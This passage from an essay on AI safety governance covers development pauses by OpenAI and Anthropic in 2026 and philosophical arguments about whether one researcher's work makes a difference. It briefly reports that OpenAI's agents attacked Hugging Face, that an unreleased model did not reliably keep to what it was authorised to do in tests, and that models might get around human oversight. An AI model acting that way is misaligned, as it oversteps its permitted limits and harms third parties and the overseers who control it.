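He also expects most of the risk to come from internal use, which usually begins before release. A requirement tied to release comes too late to address that risk, and it may lead people to think a model is harmless until customers have it. It also doesn't cover models that a company never sells. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of capabilities instead of more tests before release.

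OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

Greenblatt thinks that moving the requirement to the start of internal use or training would make the rush worse and that companies would resist it. He prefers reports every three months, including reports on unreleased models that are much more capable than the public ones. A quarterly report can't protect people from a model that becomes dangerous the day after the report comes out. He therefore wants safeguards to have a buffer, ideally strong enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months.

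Greenblatt acknowledges that the buffer works only while progress is fairly slow and steady. If AI doubled the pace of progress, safeguards with a six-month buffer would be out of date in three months, and a quarterly report could arrive just as they stopped being adequate. His case for regular reporting is still good after the acceleration of 2026, but three months between reports looks too long for the leading companies. His argument is also stronger against requiring paperwork before release than against withholding a system that has failed a safety test.

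### The waits of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Giving the whole AI safety field those two extra weeks before the example's 2029 deadline would have added 77 units and raised the chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point.

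The second pause came closer to making development wait for safety work, because OpenAI set no end date. In late September it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

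The decision to shelve the model probably protected customers, and it is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product after a bad test result. But the company decided this after training the model, and it had to run the model to discover the problem. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

In September OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before further frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other industries where failures can be deadly. Making training wait for a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so training stops by default if nobody can make a convincing argument. But a company that judges its own safety case has a strong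 incentive to find it convincing.

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The company has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing.

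This delay comes early enough to help prevent theft and improve training methods. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In the example, six weeks of work by the whole field adds about 230 units, or a third of a percentage point. A hundred extra people add only about 12 units in six weeks, though they would add 100 if they stayed for a year. The delay gains the 230 units only if Anthropic's next model would have set the deadline. If a rival trains an equally dangerous model on schedule, the deadline T does not move, but the extra hundred people's work is still useful.

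We can't tell from these waits whether a gate would hold for years. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week wait is a real sacrifice, but a company can survive it. A two-year wait would be a much harder test.

### Slowing the whole field

Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. In the example, two more years at 2,000 units a year would raise the chance of success by only 4.9 percentage points. To halve the risk, from 67% to 33%, people would have to raise the total from 10,000 units to 100,000 by working more than 22 times as fast for both years. His claim is too optimistic if the difficulty is as uncertain as the log-uniform distribution implies, but it could be right if late work is far more productive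 than earlier work, or if D is only slightly above what people have already done.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Permanent evaluators also partly address Greenblatt's objection, because they can watch training and internal use without waiting for a release.

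Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly 6 to 12 months, so they would lose that lead during a slowdown of one or two years unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that this is why he wants tighter limits on chip exports and better protection against theft. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might one day help them verify a slowdown but doesn't commit either of them to one.

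Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws to slow AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a major new model or used it internally, and regulators could block either step. These checks would happen much closer to the point where the danger begins. He also proposes that companies wait before using a new model to develop more powerful ones, at first for 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

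Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to a year to a year and a half.

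In theory, the longer waits would thus give roughly the extra time that Amodei asked for in September. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company's researchers could keep improving the next model themselves during each wait, with help from older models. If AI made each generation faster to build, a wait of fixed length would slow progress proportionally more, which is a point in favour of the idea.

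Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner by competing for the lead, even though it hopes to lead a "race to the top" in which they copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. If Anthropic's own progress has brought T forward by more than six weeks, its delay has offset only part of that speedup.

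## What one person's contribution is worth under each structure

The leaders of an AI company can move a deadline by weeks, but most people can offer only something small, such as a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided or a year of research. Both kinds of contribution face the objection of causal inefficacy, which is that one person's contribution makes no difference to the outcome. Philosophers have developed several replies in debates about pollution, voting and eating meat, but not all of them apply to safety work with a deadline.

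### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers someone who drives a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday for fun. He examines the moral principles that might forbid this and concludes that none of them shows that people are obliged to cut their own emissions. He argues partly that climate change is so vast that it would be just as bad if the driver stayed at home. According to lecture notes on the paper, he does accept that it would be morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who often drive wastefully should perhaps feel guilty.

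An act can be worth doing even if nobody has a duty to do it, so staying at home could be worth something even if he is right about duty. It would be worth nothing if the drive changed nothing, but the drive does raise the temperature. If it emits 15 kg of carbon dioxide, an invented figure, it warms the planet by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ °C. At Bressler's central rate of one death per 7,309 tonnes, it causes an expected 1/490,000 of a death.

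A safety researcher could say that AI would be just as dangerous if she had chosen another career, and she would almost certainly be right. In the log-uniform example, once people have completed 10,000 units, one more raises the chance of success by only 1.45 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 69,000. Causal inefficacy describes safety work better than it describes emissions, and the value of safety work comes entirely from the rare case in which one contribution makes the difference.

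### Rare triggers

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that an individual act can matter even if acts of its kind rarely make a difference. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably not affect the order, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. This is also true if the butcher orders 50 or 100 at a time, because the chance of triggering an order falls in proportion to its size.

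Whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy a chicken in total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy one, any of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have changed the number of orders, since 66 sales also lead to two.

All of this also applies to the deadline model, which has a single trigger. If a problem needs 10,000 units of work and people complete exactly 10,000, every unit was decisive, including those from the earliest years, and each researcher could truthfully say that the world survived because of her. If they complete 10,001, no single unit was decisive and none of the researchers could truthfully say this.

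Kagan finds it harder to deal with harm that seems to have no trigger. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches that together cause agony, though each raises the current too little for the victim to feel. He argues that such a case is impossible. The victim says he is in no pain when every switch is off and in pain when every switch is on, so his answer must change at some point as the switches are turned on, and the switch that changes it makes a difference he can feel.

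The philosopher Julia Nefsky has disputed whether every collective harm has thresholds of this kind. The answer matters less for the climate than one might expect, because a death or a failed harvest is bad whether or not anyone can feel the extra heat. The harm from an AI catastrophe would also be easy to perceive.

### Buffers

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often know enough to rule out being the trigger. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying one shirt leads Richard to print about one more. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the expected effect is almost nothing.

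If monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500 (invented figures), the chance that one purchase takes sales past 18,000 is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying that by 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of 6 × 10⁻⁸ of a shirt.

Buffers like Richard's unsold stock can keep a person's choice from reducing emissions. If one passenger stays home, for example, an airline may fly the same plane with an empty seat. Burning petrol in a car involves no such buffer because the carbon dioxide goes straight into the air. Budolfson also thinks that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce, but this example is less convincing. If a station changes its output in steps of 1,000 kilowatts and demand varies unpredictably by many thousands, a lamp that uses a tenth of a kilowatt has about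 a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a step, so its expected effect equals the power it uses. A buffer reliably absorbs small changes only if people can predict that the total will stay well away from the threshold.

The same test applies to safety work. If people knew that the problem needed about 15,000 units of work and that they had completed only 10,000, the gap would act as a buffer. When the amount needed follows a log-uniform distribution, nobody can identify such a gap. Budolfson's objection depends on evidence of a buffer, which is available for supply chains but mostly missing for AI safety.

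It may count more against the step from research to use. A company might have time to build only three new safeguards into its next model, however many good ones researchers propose. An extra proposal then helps only if it is better than one of the three the company would otherwise have chosen.

### Unstable weather and unstable history

Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. As Bakshi (2023) explains in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Broome reasons that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change now leads to completely different weather within a few decades. One Sunday drive will therefore change when and where typhoons form and which people cholera strikes, so some people who would have died will live and others will die instead.

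Broome thinks the drive is certain to do either good or harm. The two are about equally likely, but the extra carbon dioxide tilts the balance slightly towards harm. He measures this expected harm with the social cost of carbon, which is about $4 for 15 kg. In *How much harm does each of us do?* (Broome, 2021), he tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong.

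Bakshi objects that the argument would make too many acts wrong. Breathing out also releases carbon dioxide and disturbs the atmosphere, so people would have to skip a breath whenever they could. Staying at home disturbs the atmosphere too, so driving and not driving would both be wrong.

Neither objection seems to succeed. Breathing adds almost nothing to the stock of carbon in the air, because the carbon in a person's breath comes from food, and so from plants that recently absorbed it. Bakshi answers that any expected harm above zero is enough for Broome's argument, but almost any benefit would outweigh a harm that small. Staying at home does change the weather, but the two choices have to be compared, and driving leaves more carbon in the air.

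Human affairs may be as sensitive to small changes as the weather is. A researcher who joins a laboratory affects who else gets a job there, what other people read and which projects they start. Ten years later, any of this could change how a company handles a dangerous system. The claim that safety work "almost always changes nothing" is therefore true only in the deadline model, where nothing matters except the total. In reality, to use invented figures, one person's year of work might have a 1% chance of turning a catastrophe into a success and a 0.99855% chance of doing the opposite. The net increase in the chance of success would still be 1.45 × 10⁻⁵.

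Broome's argument carries over to AI safety research only if the research also does more good than harm on average. Someone who avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions can largely take this for granted because of the physics, but a researcher who relies on expected value has to ask whether it is true of her work. Some safety methods make AI systems more useful, which attracts investment and could bring the deadline closer.

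### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome by making a contribution that is not superfluous, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016), she describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, without believing that it will change the result. If challenged, the voter may say instead that the vote expresses her support or fulfils a duty, but Nefsky thinks her original view gets something importantly right.

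This would greatly improve a safety researcher's chances of having helped. In the three-deadline example, if people reach 2027 with 5,000 units complete and no solution, they have a 39% chance of finishing enough work in time. A person who contributes then has only about a 1 in 127,000 chance of making the difference. But if the effort succeeds, that person can say they helped, because it might still have failed for lack of work when they joined. Someone who contributes after the deadline, or after others have solved the problem, cannot say this.

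The 39% doesn't help her decide how much effort to make, because her chance of having helped would be the same if she worked for ten years instead of one. Fanciullo objects in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that helping in Nefsky's sense may not give anyone a reason to act. Nefsky's account seems more useful for explaining why thousands of people could share the credit for a success than for deciding how one of them should spend next year.

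This defence is less necessary for a tonne of carbon dioxide, which changes the temperature by itself. Some philosophers still prefer to start with the group. *Climate Harms* (2019) questions the strength of the argument from expected harm, and argues that the harm carbon emitters do collectively gives people a better reason to offset their emissions.

### An equal share and the next unit

A common way to estimate one person's harm to the climate is to divide up the total. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, examines a method that takes a person's emissions d, everyone's emissions e and the total harm h, and calculates

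(d / e) × h

The result is an average. Gesang points out that it is not an expected value, because the calculation leaves out how likely the effects are.

Kagan rejects such shares altogether. In his example, five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. An equal share credits each person with five lives. That would seem to justify the fifth person in staying with the group, where his help saves no additional lives, instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die.

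An equal share of total warming is close to what one tonne adds, since the last tonne warms the planet about as much as the average one. But if damage rises with the square of total emissions, one more tonne does twice as much damage as the average one, so an equal share is only half the damage a person prevents by avoiding a tonne.

With safety work, it usually errs in the other direction. The average unit contributes the chance of success divided by the number of units, z. With log-uniform difficulty,

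value of the next unit / value of the average unit = 1 / ln(z/x)

where x is the lower bound on the difficulty, 1,000 units in the example. The values are then

| Units completed | Chance of success | Average unit | Next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 33% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 67% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |

A researcher who claimed an equal share after 10,000 units would overstate the value of her year by a factor of 2.3. In a young field she would understate it, because the first 1,000 units have no chance of solving the problem by themselves and lower the average. An equal share matches the value of her year at about 2,700 units.

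When more people emit, the next tonne does more harm, so avoiding it is worth more. The next unit of safety research, however, is worth less when more people do that research.

### One large gamble or many small ones

A person who avoids 400 tonnes over a lifetime (an invented figure) prevents about 0.05 of a death on Bressler's central estimate. Most such people will prevent none, ignoring the unpredictable effects that every act has on the weather. But the deaths they might prevent are spread over centuries and continents, so the total for a large group is fairly predictable. A thousand people who each avoid 400 tonnes would prevent about 55 deaths, probably between 40 and 70 if the deaths are independent. Uncertainty about the death rate per tonne would widen that range, because any error in the rate affects everyone's savings in the same way.

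A large group of safety researchers doesn't get the same reassurance, because all their work affects the same event. If a thousand people each add one unit to the 10,000, they raise the chance of success from 33.3% to 34.7%, which leaves a 98.6% chance that their combined work doesn't change the outcome.

Many people dislike that kind of gamble. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. Spending it on preventing human extinction might have a one in a trillion trillion chance of succeeding, while giving it to a global health charity is much more likely to do some modest good. Many people in her position choose the health charity even when they think trying to prevent extinction has a higher expected value, and they explain this as caution about risk.

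The explanation works only if the risk they want to avoid is making no difference themselves. Someone who wanted to avoid bad outcomes for the world might well put more money into preventing extinction, though Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of caution can also be a reason to put in less.

A simple formula shows how strong the aversion can be. Let a person value saving N lives at √N, so that each further life she saves counts for less. With 8 billion lives at stake, a unit of safety work saves an expected 116,000. She values it at 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ × √(8 billion), or about 1.3, which is what she would give to saving 1.7 lives for certain. She would therefore choose to save two people for certain. (The square root is only an illustration, and a milder aversion would give a less extreme answer.)

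Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting a better world. In their example, if the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing after heads and 21 after tails. The world then ends up at 20 or 10 under A, and at 10 or 21 under B, with equal chances. B is better for the world, since it offers the same chance of 10 and replaces the 20 with 21. Yet a person who values the difference she makes by its square root prefers A, because A guarantees that she achieves something.

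Groups can do worse in the same way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both take the risk, exactly one will succeed, so together they would save four lives and do no harm. But if each is sufficiently averse to saving nobody, both choose the safe project, and they save four lives but also do some harm. The same could happen in safety research. Suppose two methods are both risky, but one will work if the other fails. Researchers who each want to be sure of contributing something may try neither.

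Greaves and colleagues discuss whether the desire to make a difference might make sense as part of wanting a meaningful life, and they do not conclude that the desire is always wrong. Wanting a meaningful life is a respectable reason for someone to choose work with visible results, but the results then matter partly for her own sake.

Broome's argument also makes the contrast between climate and AI safety less sharp. If every drive changes which people die in storms decades from now, someone who avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide can't be certain what difference that makes, just as someone working on AI safety can't be certain of their own effect. Only the expected reduction in harm from avoiding that tonne is small and steady.

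### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A different rule treats very small chances as zero, however great the reward. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it with cases in which people who follow expected value end up poor and close to death. In one case, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands money and promises an absurdly large reward that he will almost certainly not deliver.

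Whether the rule would dismiss a unit of safety work depends on the probability threshold one chooses. A chance of 1 in 69,000 is small, but drivers fasten their seat belts against a much smaller chance of dying on a single journey. Dismissing Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion is easier to justify.

The result also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose the rule ignores probabilities below one in a million. A year of research is above that threshold, but each of the year's 2,000 working hours adds a probability of only about 1 in 140 million. The rule would value each hour at zero and the whole year at its full expected value.

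Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason to ignore some tiny chances. Our evidence is often too coarse to give a very unlikely outcome a definite probability, so rounding it to zero can be reasonable. This applies to the mugger, because we know almost nothing about the mugger's promise. For safety work, evidence might help us estimate the effect of a larger change, such as how much doubling the total from 10,000 units to 20,000 would improve the odds. If the answer is ten percentage points, each of the added units contributes 1 in 100,000 on average. That estimate may be badly wrong, but it is no less reliable because each unit's share is tiny.

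As Greaves and colleagues point out, it also matters which probabilities the rule ignores. The probability that Evie makes a difference is tiny, but the probability of extinction may not be. In the safety example, success has a probability of one in three and failure two in three, so a rule that ignored only improbable outcomes would ignore neither. The rule dismisses the researcher's contribution only if it is applied to the probability that she makes a difference. If every researcher applied it that way, they would all stay at home and the group would lose its one-in-three chance of success.

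### Judging by the group

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, therefore suggests looking at what people can achieve together. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains her comparison with asteroid defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people can each launch a small rocket at an approaching asteroid, and that each rocket has an independent one-in-a-million chance of deflecting it. If everyone launches, they have a 63% chance of survival, but if everyone treats their own rocket's chance as zero, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. It seems absurd to recommend a rule that gives up that chance of survival.

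Kosonen thinks the group's chance of preventing extinction is large enough to count. On an estimate described in the summary as conservative, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. At the invented price used earlier, $500,000 per researcher-year, that money would buy 2,000 units, each lowering the risk by 1 in 200 million. In the example with 10,000 units complete, the same 2,000 units would add 2.6 percentage points. Someone who accepted only the conservative estimate would need the group argument much more than someone who accepted the example.

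One objection is that a researcher decides only for herself. As Kagan puts it, "I am not the group, but only a member of the group". If the other 999,999 people have already decided whether to launch their rockets, her choice changes the odds by at most one in a million, whatever the group could have achieved. It is also unclear which group she should consider, because she belongs to a team, a company and a field, each with a different chance of success.

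This objection is strong against using the group's probability to measure the value of one person's work. A researcher who adds one unit hasn't produced a one-in-three chance of survival, and if she claimed she had, she could justify almost any sacrifice. But the group's probability is a good reason to reject a rule under which every member would stay at home. Someone who drops that rule and goes back to expected value can calculate the value of her own unit without a theory about which group she belongs to.

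A deadline also limits what anyone can gain by joining a group. In the three-deadline example, people have a 53% chance, as seen today, of completing enough work in time. A person who finishes a unit in 2032 could have been part of that success in only 43% of cases, because in the others the deadline was 2029. For a unit finished in 2040, this falls to 22%. A programme that employed a thousand people but produced its first results in 2050 would miss all three deadlines, so none of its members would have helped to meet one.
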